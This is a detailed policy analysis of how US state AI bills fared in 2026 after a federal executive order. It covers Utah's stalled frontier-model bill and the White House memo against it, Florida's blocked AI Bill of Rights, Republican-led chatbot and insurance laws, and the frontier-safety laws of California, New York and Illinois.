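Fiefia told the committee that the bill would not touch AI development or micromanage algorithms, according to Utah News Dispatch's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*. He was right that it set no safety standard for models. But it required developers to comply with the plans they published, and those plans had to cover decisions made before a model reached the public, so his critics could fairly say that the bill reached into development.

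The bill let developers black out details to protect national security or trade secrets, and it let the state office accept a different way of complying if federal reporting rules became at least as strict. The order's exemptions covered the bill's child-protection half but not its catastrophic-risk half. The bill also resembled California's law on frontier models, which David Sacks, then the president's chief adviser on AI, had criticized as part of a patchwork of state rules.

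### How HB 286 stopped

Several news reports suggest that the White House memo of 12 February stopped the bill. That depends on the order of events:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 January | The legislature publishes HB 286, a day before the session opens |
| 27 January | A House committee recommends it, 8 to 0 |
| 5 February | It reaches the House floor, and the House "circles" it |
| 12 February | The White House sends its memo |
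| 3 March | The House moves the bill from the floor calendar to the Rules Committee |
| 6 March | The House files the bill among those that did not pass, and the session ends at midnight |

The House steps come from the log of actions reproduced in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), a page on the bill tracker PRIA. In an official letter, the committee's chair, Jon Hawkins (2026), confirmed the committee vote and reported that two members were absent. A tracker run by the Better Utah Institute, which supported the bill, lists the same sequence of floor actions.

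In Utah, circling a bill means setting it aside without a vote while keeping its place on the calendar. The House can return to a circled bill at any time, so circling does not necessarily kill it. For example, the Senate circled another of Fiefia's bills on 4 March and voted on it the next day.

The House circled HB 286 on 5 February, a week before the memo. The best evidence is a copy of a third tracker's page, FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), saved on 7 February. It already lists the 5 February date, so the date cannot be a later mistake.

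UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* gives these events in the reverse order. It reports that the House majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to circle the bill and that the White House had sent its statement "just days earlier". UPR may well be right about Snider, but its timing conflicts with the log. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the Senate, but it never left the House and never had a final vote there.

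The memo therefore did not cause the first delay, but White House phone calls may have. Axios' *Scoop*, the February report that revealed the memo, cited a source who said that White House officials had spoken to Fiefia several times "over the past two weeks" and urged him not to move the bill forward. Axios published after the memo was written on 12 February and before other outlets were discussing it on 19 February, so the two weeks began between 29 January and 5 February. This was after the unanimous committee vote and at about the time the House circled the bill. At least one call could have come before the delay, but Axios did not date individual calls, and nobody has reported that Snider knew of them.

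In its one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), the White House called the bill "unfixable" and objected that it "goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". It cited no law and asked for no amendment. According to Axios's source, officials had been no more specific by phone, and one had told Fiefia that nothing he could do would satisfy the White House. The Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, which handles the president's relations with states, addressed the memo to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican Senate majority leader, although the bill was still in the House.

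The House still had more than three weeks to take up the bill when the memo arrived, and the memo may help explain why it never did. KUER said on 19 February that the memo seemed to have worked, but noted that the bill had been stuck since the start of the month. Fiefia told the station that he saw the memo as the start of "a future partnership and dialogue".

### The reasons Utah's leaders gave

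Utah's leaders had been talking to the White House about AI before Fiefia published his bill. On 13 January the Senate president, Stuart Adams, told the editorial board of Deseret News (2026) and KSL that the administration had "backed away" from challenging Utah's existing AI laws. Adams credited the state's approach, which lets the technology develop quickly with some regulation. Utah's AI office, for example, can shield companies from liability while it works with them on new rules. This account comes only from Utah's side, but it suggests that legislative leaders believed they had an understanding with the White House and had something to lose by passing a different kind of law.

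A week later Cullimore, who had sponsored most of the state's earlier AI laws, already had doubts about HB 286. In KSL's *Deadly AI relationships with children?*, he said that Utah had always wanted a "super light touch" on how companies develop AI, and that the bill could "conflict with the intent of the executive order". He thought the bill needed work but did not call it dead. The order had thus begun to influence a Republican leader who already disliked the bill on other grounds, before any reported White House contact about it.

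After the memo, legislators mentioned the administration's objections more often. Michael McKell, the bill's Republican sponsor in the Senate, said on 17 February that the White House had national security concerns, but did not explain them when KUER asked. The House speaker, Mike Schultz, told reporters he could understand the administration's worries about states "telling the federal government around what to do on national security". The bill's text gives that objection little support, because its duties fell on developers and it excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

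On 2 March Schultz gave Deseret News another reason, saying the bill "went well beyond protecting kids" and lawmakers needed more time to study it. The next day, as the House sent the bill back to its Rules Committee, Cullimore repeated that the bill regulated a general technology instead of a particular use. Margaret Busse, who ran the state department that houses the AI office, made the same distinction.

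Cullimore's objection is the most credible, because he made it in January and did not change it. It is less clear whether Schultz would have held the bill back without White House involvement. His first explanation was about the administration, and no Republican had opposed the bill in his chamber's committee vote.

The bill's supporters tried to revive it. Nine parents whose children had died or suffered harm after heavy use of AI-driven platforms wrote to Schultz, Cullimore, Adams and the governor. They complained that the White House had offered neither a specific objection nor an amendment. In a January poll, more than 90% of Utah voters backed each component of HB 286 and 61% opposed Trump's order. Two groups that campaign for AI safety laws, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, commissioned the poll, which is a reason to treat its lopsided results with caution.

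A survey by the Sutherland Institute, a Utah think tank, had more mixed results. It found that 87% of voters wanted some or heavy regulation of AI businesses, but 80% thought monitoring a child's use of AI was mainly the parents' job. Legislators could cite the survey for or against the bill. Neither poll gives much reason to think that public opposition sank it.

### Utah's other AI bills

Utah legislators did not give up on AI after the memo. News reports disagree about the results, partly because journalists described bills as advancing in the last two weeks of the session, before the final votes. The outcomes were:

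| Bill | Main subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| HB 276 | Consent for AI-made intimate images, and records of how an image was altered | Became law |
| HB 273 | Technology in classrooms, including AI | Became law |
| SB 256 | Defamation and the use of a person's identity, including in AI deepfakes | Became law |
| HB 438 | Safety rules for companion chatbots | Failed in the Senate |
| HB 286 | Safety and child protection plans for frontier developers | Never had a House vote |

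Governor Spencer Cox, a Republican, signed HB 273 on 18 March (Utah Governor's Office, *Gov. Cox signs 72 bills in the 2026 General Legislative Session*, 2026) and HB 276 six days later (Utah Governor's Office, *Gov. Cox signs 47 bills in the 2026 General Legislative Session*, 2026). He also signed Cullimore's SB 256 (Utah Governor's Office, *Gov. Cox takes action on remaining bills*). FOX 13 (2026) reported that a bill against AI-generated child sexual abuse images passed. Legilist's *Artificial Intelligence Bills* wrongly lists HB 286 as having passed the House.

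HB 438, also by Fiefia, applied to companion chatbots, which simulate a personal relationship with the user. It would have required them to remind minors every hour that they were not talking to a person, direct users who expressed suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and get consent before using a minor's data. It also would have barred them from producing content promoting suicide or self-harm.

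This was the kind of AI law Utah's leaders said they preferred, because it regulated a particular product and protected children. In January Cullimore had expected the Senate to support it, and he became its Senate sponsor. Schultz promised the House would "for sure" move it forward. A House committee approved it on 12 February, the day of the White House memo about HB 286, and the House passed it by 68 votes to 1 on 20 February (PRIA, *Artificial Intelligence Amendments*, 2026). On 5 March the Senate defeated it by 15 votes to 12, and the Senate's secretary, Phalin Flowers (2026), notified the speaker the next day.

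Carson's "choke point" cannot explain why HB 438 failed. Leaders in both chambers backed the bill, and it lost in an open Senate vote, where Democrats held far too few seats to defeat it alone. The White House is not known to have opposed it. Some senators may have objected to late changes rather than to the idea, since the bill had gone through several versions, three of them dated the day of the vote.

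The vote also weakens the claim that the memo killed HB 286. The Senate rejected a narrower bill that its majority leader supported, so it might well have rejected HB 286, a broader bill that he had criticized since January. The White House probably helped keep HB 286 off the House floor, but the bill could easily have failed later anyway.

### After Utah's session

Fiefia was already running against Dan McCay, the Republican incumbent, for a state Senate seat. McCay told the Associated Press he was glad HB 286 had failed, because its whistleblower and disclosure rules "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business". Fiefia made AI regulation central to his campaign. He told voters that defending states' rights mattered most when their own party held the White House, because that showed the commitment was sincere.

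In the Republican primary on 23 June, he beat McCay, the sitting senator, by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast. Voters may have had many reasons to replace McCay, but his challenger's open disagreement with Trump's AI policy did not prevent him from winning the nomination. The result gave other Utah Republicans little reason to fear that their voters would punish them over AI.

Fiefia will have another chance to bring a frontier-model bill in 2027, this time in the chamber that rejected his chatbot rules, but Congress could make the effort pointless. Broadband Breakfast notes that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would block the core of HB 286, though the parts protecting minors would be more likely to survive.

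*It's too late for the midterms* (Rikard-Bell, 2026) reported in August that other Utah legislators planned to use the 2027 session to restrict AI in election campaigns. Cox had said in February that AI regulation "should be left to the states", but HB 286 never reached his desk. In September he joined governors of both parties in urging Congress to act, and called for whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports, according to *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection* (Gehrke, 2026). Utah's House had declined to vote on either idea six months earlier.

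### Florida's AI Bill of Rights

Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, led the push for a state AI law. He announced his "AI Bill of Rights" in early December 2025, a week before Trump signed the order. He wanted to give parents control over their children's use of AI, make companies tell customers when they were talking to a chatbot, and stop AI systems from posing as licensed therapists. Florida's Senate took up the proposal as SB 482. Riccardi describes the bill's main provisions as parental controls for minors who use AI and a ban on systems that use a person's likeness without permission.

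DeSantis's bill, SB 482, was aimed at how people use AI rather than largely at the companies that build the most powerful models, as Utah's HB 286 was. It therefore avoided Cullimore's main objection. Its protections for minors were also close to the subjects the order exempted. If a bill's content decided its fate in Republican-led states, SB 482 should have had the better chance.

The Florida Senate, where Republicans held a large majority, passed SB 482 overwhelmingly during the regular session, but the House did not take it up. DeSantis then added AI to the agenda of a special session he called for late April, and the Senate passed the bill again. Under the state's constitution, a governor can call legislators back and tell them what to consider, but cannot make them vote. House Speaker Daniel Perez, who largely controls which bills reach the floor, again declined to bring up the bill.

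Utah's leaders based their case on the details of their bill, but Perez said that AI policy was a matter for Washington. Trump held the same position, so on its face this is a clear example of a Republican leader deferring to a Republican president.

### Deference to Washington or a feud with the governor

Perez had another possible motive, because he and DeSantis had been fighting since early 2025. That January, DeSantis called a special session on immigration. Perez and the Senate's leader immediately closed it, opened their own and passed a different bill, which they named after Trump. DeSantis attacked the bill as weak. That spring a House committee investigated how $10 million from a legal settlement had gone to a charity linked to Hope Florida, a welfare programme led by the governor's wife, Casey DeSantis. The governor and the speaker also fought over taxes and spending, and by 2026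 the House had often refused DeSantis's requests.

On the day he turned down the AI bill, Perez also refused to take up the governor's vaccine bill. Deference to Washington on AI cannot explain the vaccine decision, since Trump's order doesn't address vaccines. A feud with DeSantis could explain both refusals, as could a general view that the governor should not set the House's agenda in a special session.

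That coincidence suggests that Perez's stated reason was a pretext, but it doesn't prove it. He could have rejected the two bills that day for different reasons. Many Republicans in Congress also wanted to leave AI to Washington, and Perez had sided with Trump against DeSantis before. DeSantis had run against Trump for the Republican presidential nomination in 2024 and was now defying him on AI, so by blocking SB 482, Perez could both support the president and frustrate the governor.

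The feud with DeSantis probably made it easier for Perez to refuse the bill, with Trump's order giving him a respectable reason. Had the two men been allies, the speaker would have had to choose between a friendly governor's popular bill and the president's wish for a national standard. He did not face that choice in either session. Republicans in the Florida Senate voted for the bill despite the order, so loyalty to Trump did not decide the matter for the state's Republicans as a group.

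### Pressure, loyalty, lobbying and rivalry

Direct White House pressure is best documented in Utah, where the evidence includes a dated memo and a source's account of several calls. The effort also extended to other Republican-led states. In April the Associated Press reported that AI bills in Louisiana and Missouri, both Republican-controlled, had stalled because of resistance from the administration. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published the same month, described a milder result in Tennessee, where Republican senator Ken Yager told a committee on 7 April that a phone call that morning had led to an amendment deleting parts of an AI safety bill, which "was amended at the suggestion of the White House". The Utah official had offered Fiefia no such compromise. In Florida the evidence for White House influence is Perez's stated deference, rather than a memo like the one in Utah.

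The administration applied this pressure to Utah, a friendly state, before it entered any court case against a Democratic-led one. An opinion piece in Deseret News (2026) pointed out that the first state to face serious pushback was "a reliably red state" rather than Colorado, New York or California. The one-sentence memo made no legal argument, so it could influence only people who cared what the White House thought of them. Utah's Republican leaders had reason to care, but the same memo would probably have achieved nothing with the Democrats who run California's legislature. Party may therefore affect which kind of pressure works on a state, even where it does not predict whether the state's legislators want AI laws.

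Loyalty to Trump is harder to separate from agreement with him. Cullimore favoured light regulation of AI developers before the order, and McCay opposed HB 286 with arguments that any business-minded conservative might use, so neither needed a president's instruction to reach those views. Loyalty also did not stop Fiefia, Cox, DeSantis or most of Florida's Senate from supporting state rules. It probably mattered most to the few people who decided which bills got a vote, since they dealt with the White House and would have to answer for publicly breaking with it.

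There is little evidence on industry lobbying in either state. Kevin Frazier, the defender of the order quoted in December, warned as a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute, a Utah think tank, that Fiefia's bills relied on "speculative fears" and could violate the First Amendment. His public criticism does not show that a company asked Schultz or Snider to stop the bill. Fiefia said in January that he was working with technology and AI companies on a text they could accept. In June, KSL's *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah's backyard* (2026) reported that two political committees, one linked to the AI company Anthropic and the other to its rival OpenAI, had put a combined $1.3 million into Utah's congressional primaries. The money came three months after HB 286 died, and it went to federal races. During the session, legislators may already have expected such spending,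 but there is no direct evidence that this changed a vote.

Local rivalry is a major cause in Florida but hardly a factor in Utah, where the governor and legislative leaders had no comparable feud over AI. It is also the cause most likely to disappear soon, because Perez's two-year term as speaker ended after the November 2026 election and DeSantis leaves office in January 2027. If Florida's House refuses a similar bill under a new speaker and governor, Perez's stated reason will look more convincing than it does now.

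## Republican-led states that passed AI laws after the order

Four Republican-led states, Idaho, Nebraska, Iowa and Georgia, passed laws on companion chatbots while major AI bills failed in two others, Utah and Florida. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count twelve states with such laws, and Democrats run the other eight. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counts eight Republican trifectas for 2026, but includes states with "similar" laws, probably among them Tennessee. Tennessee's law, which LexBlog (2026) describes as less than a page long, forbids companies to advertise an AI system as a qualified mental health professional.

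Republican-led states also passed laws on health insurers' use of AI, on prices set by AI and on data centres. By July, none had passed a frontier-model law like Utah's failed HB 286.

### Georgia's chatbot law

Georgia's *Senate Bill 540* is the most demanding of the four laws. A system counts as a companion chatbot only if it remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and keeps up a dialogue about the user's personal life. Its operator must tell users that they are talking to a chatbot at the start of each session and every three hours after that, or every hour for minors.

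The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating a romance with a minor, encouraging the child to keep secrets from a parent, or acting hurt when the child tries to leave. Other banned techniques include excessive praise and unpredictable rewards meant to prolong use. Every operator must have a protocol for users who talk about suicide or self-harm and must publish the number of crisis referrals it makes each year.

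Only the attorney general can sue under the act. The penalty is up to $10,000 for each knowing violation. Each affected user and each day count as separate violations, so an operator that knowingly broke the rules with 100 users for ten days could owe up to $10 million.

All eight Senate sponsors of Georgia's SB 540 were Republicans, led by the majority leader, Jason Anavitarte. The Senate gave the bill final approval on 27 March by 44 votes to 1, and PolicyRisk's *Georgia SB 540* (2026) lists no other vote against it in any roll call. Governor Brian Kemp, a Republican, signed the bill even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology firms, had asked him to veto it. CCIA (2026) argued that the bill would undermine the privacy of users of all ages.

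The best evidence that legislators adjusted their plans to suit the White House also comes from Georgia. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia lawmakers eye AI laws amid warnings from the White House* (2026) reported that Republicans there were "wary of angering Trump". Kay Kirkpatrick, the Republican sponsor of a separate bill on health insurance, contacted the administration to check that it had no objection. Todd Jones, the Republican who co-sponsored SB 540 in the House, pointed out that the chatbot law would not start until July 2027, which gave Washington "about a year and three months to get it right".

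When Kemp signed SB 540, Anavitarte's office noted that the president's order left states a role in child safety and said the law "aligns with that agenda" (Georgia Senate's *Majority Leader Jason Anavitarte Applauds Signing of SB 540* (2026)). That statement came after the bill had passed and may have been only political messaging. Kirkpatrick's call is stronger evidence, because she made it while her bill was still before the legislature. The late start date is harder to interpret, because chatbot laws in five Democratic-led states, including Colorado and Washington, also take effect in 2027, and those states had no wish to please Trump. Georgia's interest in the subject also predated the order, since a state Senate committee had already recommended AI laws to protect children.

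### Iowa, Nebraska and Idaho

The other three states passed milder laws that closely resemble each other. Iowa's *Senate File 2417* and Nebraska's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) forbid operators to give minors "points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals" to keep them engaged. Idaho's SB 1297 "closely follows" Nebraska's text, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), although Idaho's governor signed first. The three legislatures probably worked from a common template, so the wording is weak evidence of how each interpreted the order.

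| | Georgia | Iowa | Nebraska |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final vote | 44 to 1 in the Senate | Unanimous in both chambers | 49 to 0 in its single chamber |
| Reminder to minors | Every hour | Permanent label, or every three hours | Permanent label, or every three hours |
| Age check | Before features that can produce sexual content | None | None |
| Tools for parents | For all minors | For under-13s; for teenagers as risks warrant | For under-13s; for teenagers as risks warrant |
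| Civil penalty | Up to $10,000 per knowing violation | $1,000 per violation, at most $500,000 per operator | At least $1,000 per violation, at most $500,000 per operator |

Iowa and Nebraska define a chatbot more broadly than Georgia does, covering services that mainly simulate human conversation, whether or not they build a relationship with the user. Biometric Update's *Iowa law puts labeling, AI reminder requirements on conversational chatbots* therefore treats Iowa's law as covering general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. But many of the protections apply only when the operator knows, or is reasonably certain, that a user is under 18, so a company that never asks about age can avoid much of the law. Georgia's test is stricter because it also covers operators that should have known.

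In Iowa, a Senate committee sponsored a bill restricting AI chatbots, and the Senate passed it on 24 February with 48 votes in favour (FastDemocracy, 2026). Austin Harris, a Republican, told the House that chatbots had encouraged people seeking mental health advice to harm themselves. Aime Wichtendahl, a Democrat, supported the bill but wanted the state to go further in later sessions, according to Government Technology's *Iowa Bill Restricting AI Chatbots Heads to Governor's Desk*. Neither is reported to have mentioned Trump's order. Governor Kim Reynolds, a Republican, signed the bill, which the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *State of Artificial Intelligence Laws* (2026) calls the state's first law to address AI directly.

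Nebraska's Legislature is officially nonpartisan, but Republicans hold most of its seats. Eliot Bostar, a Democrat, introduced the chatbot rules as a separate bill in January, six weeks after the order. Senators then added them to a bill on farmers' data that Mike Jacobson, a Republican, was sponsoring for Governor Jim Pillen. The combined bill passed on 10 April (Nebraska Legislature's *Ag privacy, AI protections for minors approved*), and Pillen signed it four days later. Adding the chatbot rules to a bill the Republican governor wanted must have helped them pass, though with no opposing votes they may not have needed the help.

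### Insurance, prices and data centres

Health insurers use software to decide whether to pay for treatment, including when a patient needs approval before receiving care. Bloomberg Government reported that Indiana's Republican governor, Mike Braun, signed a bill that bars health providers from relying solely on automated systems to process claims and requires the provider or another person to review them.

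Iowa also addressed insurers' use of AI in House File 2635. A House amendment would let a reviewer use AI for a first look at a prior authorization request, but not as the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading the request as not medically necessary (Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635 H-8080*). The final act also defines "downgrade", which suggests that it kept this approach. The legislature approved the act unanimously, and the Iowa Medical Society, which represents doctors, praised it (InsuranceNewsNet's *Health insurance legislation signed into law by Iowa Gov. Kim Reynolds*). AI was a small part of the act's appeal, because the act also abolishes prior authorization for cancer screening and emergency care (Sommers, 2026, *Ban on some insurance prior authorizations expected to cut red tape*).

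Kirkpatrick's bill in Georgia, SB 444, follows the same principle. It stops insurers from denying coverage based on AI output alone, and Kemp signed it in May, according to the legal aggregator ungovr. Kirkpatrick, a retired surgeon, told the Atlanta paper that insurers could use AI "all they want" to approve claims.

Nebraska also regulated dynamic pricing, in which a seller uses software to adjust prices for different conditions or customers. Brennen cites its law and one from Democratic-led Connecticut as an example of a consumer protection that states led by both parties adopted.

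Three Republican-led states passed laws on data centres, which Brennen also describes:

- Oklahoma requires electric companies to charge very large customers rates that cover the cost of serving them. A data centre that closes or cuts its use still has to pay for what the utility spent to connect it.
- In Alabama, the Public Service Commission will review contracts for very large electricity loads.
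- Idaho limits the sources from which data centres can buy water for cooling.

The administration had little to object to in these laws, because states already regulate electricity rates and water, and the laws do not affect what an AI model does. The White House was also promoting its own answer to voters' worries about electricity bills, which Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) covered in March. Republican legislators who voted to make data centres cover their own costs were close to the president's position.

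### The bills that drew White House calls

Nebraska offers the closest comparison with Utah. On 9 February, the same legislative committee heard Bostar's chatbot bill and LB1083, sponsored by the Republican senator Tanya Storer. Like HB 286, LB1083 would have required safety plans from large frontier developers and child protection plans from large chatbot providers. Storer told the committee that her bill complied with Trump's order because the order let states limit AI where minors were concerned, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *AI safety regulations considered*. So at least one Republican sponsor had the exemptions in mind, although her bill failed.

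Nobody testified against either bill that day. The state attorney general's office supported Storer's LB1083, while Google and the Greater Omaha Chamber backed Bostar's chatbot bill (Nebraska Legislature's *LB1185* (2026)). In March CCIA (2026) wrote to Storer to oppose LB1083. White House officials also pressed Nebraska lawmakers for changes, and Axios reported in April that an amendment had confined the bill to chatbots. By then the Legislature was about to pass Bostar's chatbot rules, so the narrowed LB1083 would have added little. The Legislature postponed it indefinitely on 17 April (LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026)).

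Both Nebraska bills aimed to protect children, and the same Republican-majority chamber considered both. In content, they differed mainly in that Storer's regulated how developers manage the risks of their most powerful models. Business support also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the White House's influence, but it makes it hard to argue that a child-safety purpose was enough.

In Tennessee, Ken Yager's AI safety bill failed even though it was amended after a White House call to accommodate the administration. Yager said the amended bill regulated "only chatbots", but StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) described a version that still required safety plans from frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, which campaigned for the bill, told a state advisory council that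 the order's child-safety exemption covered the bill because it dealt with child safety and transparency and did not tell companies how to build models. NetChoice, a trade association that opposed the bill, replied that the exemption was narrow and that the bill's duties on catastrophic risk fell "well outside" it. NetChoice had the better reading because the exemption covered only the child-protection provisions, as with HB 286.

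The Tennessee House passed the bill by 92 votes to 1 on 16 April (LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026)), but the Senate never passed it. Legislators turned two other chatbot bills into requests for studies by the Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations, which does not expect to finish its final report on one of them until January 2028 (TACIR's *Research Plan* (2026)). One of those bills would have made it a felony to knowingly train AI in ways that might cause harms such as encouraging suicide. The short law on mental health claims was the only chatbot regulation that passed, and Governor Bill Lee had signed it six days before the White House call.

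Missouri is one of the few states with evidence that the broadband threat slowed a bill. Joe Nicola, a Republican state senator, proposed making the owner or operator of an AI system responsible for the harm it causes. He told The Daily Signal (*White House Strong-Arms 2 More States on AI*, 2026) that two fellow Republicans stalled the floor debate because they feared losing BEAD money. The Daily Signal put the sum at almost $90 million, but MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* gave $900 million. Nicola answered that Texas had passed an AI law and lost nothing. He then called Alex Meyer, who ran the White House office that had sent the Utah memo. Meyer told him that the bill was too broad, that some penalties were "a bit steep", and that its limits on developers could hinder innovation. Nicola was soon writing an eleventh version of the bill.

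The Daily Signal also reported that the White House contacted Florida's House speaker, Daniel Perez, and his staff in February about opposing Governor DeSantis's AI bill. Perez's stated deference to Washington followed, or at least coincided with, this direct pressure. The White House intervened even though that bill, too, included protections for minors.

A Wall Street Journal report, summarized by PYMNTS, named six Republican-controlled states where the White House had lobbied against transparency or safety rules for AI developers: Florida, Utah, Nebraska, Missouri, Tennessee and Louisiana. In Nebraska, the reported lobbying was against Storer's bill, not the chatbot rules that passed. The list does not include Georgia, Iowa, Idaho, Indiana, Oklahoma or Alabama. Private calls may have gone unreported, but the known contacts are consistent with MultiState's view that the administration was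 blocking rules for frontier models while letting child-protection rules for chatbots proceed.

### Whether the exemptions steered legislators

Brennen suggests that the order may have moved states towards child safety and data centres by signalling which subjects were safer. MultiState also describes chatbot rules as the safer path. Both plausibly explain how a cautious legislator would choose a bill, and Georgia shows that some Republicans were cautious.

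Still, Brennen acknowledges that chatbots and data centres would probably have attracted attention anyway. California and New York passed chatbot laws in 2025, before the order, and states also began to create special electricity rates for data centres that year. Republican-led states also legislated on insurance and pricing, which are not among the order's exemptions. According to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), the White House said it would not target state laws that protect consumers or prevent fraud. That promise went further than the order's exemptions and may have given the insurance and pricing laws some informal protection.

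Whom a bill regulated is a better predictor of whether it passed. The insurance laws apply to those who handle claims, and the data-centre laws apply to utilities and their customers. The chatbot laws in Georgia, Iowa and Nebraska each protect an AI developer from liability when another company runs the chatbot. OpenAI would still have to follow the rules for ChatGPT, because it operates that service itself. But the rules concern what the chatbot tells its users, and leave the company free to decide how to train a model and whether to release it. HB 286 and Storer's bill would have regulated those decisions, and both failed.

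A bill aimed at operators had a better chance in a Republican-led state, but it still needed leaders willing to bring it to a vote and a majority willing to pass it. Florida's bill was an exception to the pattern even though it was mostly about the use of AI. Utah's Senate voted down a chatbot bill, and Tennessee legislators put off most of their chatbot proposals.

Public pressure helps explain why the successful bills passed almost without opposition. Legislators in Georgia and Iowa talked about children and self-harm, and doctors wanted the insurance rules. In Utah, however, the House never voted on HB 286, even though bereaved parents campaigned for it. Pressure from parents may be why Republican-led states wanted to act on AI, but it did not overcome objections to regulating developers.

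### How Republican and Democratic chatbot laws differ

Brennen finds that bills with Republican support are more likely to require strong age verification and parental oversight. This fits a party that often presents online safety as a matter of parents' rights. In Florida, for example, a Republican bill would have required parental consent before minors could use certain chatbots. Bloomberg Government reported that it sat in committee for almost two months.

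The laws that states passed divide less neatly along party lines. Tobey and colleagues identify Democratic-led Colorado and Republican-led Georgia as the two states that require operators to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate a user's age. Georgia's requirement is narrower because it applies only to features that may generate sexually explicit content. Inside Privacy's *State and Federal Developments in Minors’ Privacy in 2026* (2026) groups Georgia with Connecticut and Colorado because all three require parental control tools for all users under 18. Iowa and Nebraska require them without qualification only for children under 13.

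Connecticut, a Democratic-led state, has the strictest rule for minors. It bars companies from offering them a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Most other states require only reasonable measures to prevent bad outputs, so a company there can comply even if its safeguards sometimes fail.

The states also differ over who can sue. Democratic-led Oregon lets individuals sue chatbot companies for damages fixed by statute, as JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) notes. Iowa and Nebraska rule out private suits, and so does Idaho, according to AI Law Wiki's *AI & Law News for April 1, 2026* (2026). This matters to companies because private lawyers can bring far more cases than a state attorney general does. But Tennessee's Republican legislature allowed private suits in its law on mental health claims.

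## California, New York and Illinois: Democratic-led states that went ahead

By July 2026, three Democratic-led states and no Republican-led ones had passed laws on how developers manage the risks of their most powerful models. California and New York enacted theirs in late 2025, and Illinois followed almost seven months after Trump signed the order.

### What the three laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, came first. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they apply safety standards and best practices, and must file summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which takes reports from the public as well (Governor of California, 2025).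 The act protects employees who disclose significant dangers and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties. It requires disclosure but does not require developers to get the state's permission before releasing a model.

EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* calls SB 53 a "pared down version" of SB 1047, Scott Wiener's earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom objected that SB 1047 set strict standards based on a model's size without properly considering whether it was used in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). California had therefore backed away from tougher frontier AI rules more than a year before the order.

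New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which Alex Bores co-sponsored. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed it in December 2025, about a week after Trump signed his order. As New York governors often do, she signed it on the understanding that the Legislature would pass agreed changes the following year, and the Legislature amended the act in March 2026.

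Illinois modelled its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on the other two. A briefing from the law firm Skadden by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, compares the three:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, and more than $100 million in computing costs | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
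| Developers with the main duties | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk catastrophic | More than 50 | 100 | More than 50 |
| Time to report a safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

All three laws count the same kinds of danger as catastrophic, and these closely match those in Utah's failed HB 286. The reporting deadlines differ more than the definitions. A company that must report an incident to New York within three days gains little from having fifteen days in California, so national companies are likely to follow the shorter deadline.

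HB 286 also had the same thresholds for computing power, revenue and mass injury as California and Illinois, the same fines as Illinois, and the same 15-day reporting deadline as California. Apart from its child-protection half, the Utah bill that the White House called "unfixable" was therefore similar to laws that Democratic-led states had adopted or were about to adopt.

### The Illinois audit

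Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, if that is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and whether its internal controls work. The auditor's report must explain each failure and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

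*Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), Capitol News Illinois's report on the signing, includes two opposing complaints about this audit. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, thought the audit was too weak, because a developer can write a weak safety plan, follow it faithfully, pass and still release a risky model. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, thought it was too demanding, because private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them. The lack of agreed standards supports both complaints. It makes an auditor's judgement harder to check, and it is a reason to audit a company against its own promises, since there is no accepted measure of how safe a model has to be.

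Dougherty also reported that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to fall under its law, but the law firms disagree. Levi and colleagues call the Illinois requirement unique, Wilson Sonsini calls it a first for any state AI law, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes Illinois as the first state to mandate outside safety audits. The lawyers are more likely to be right because they were comparing the statutes for clients who must obey them.

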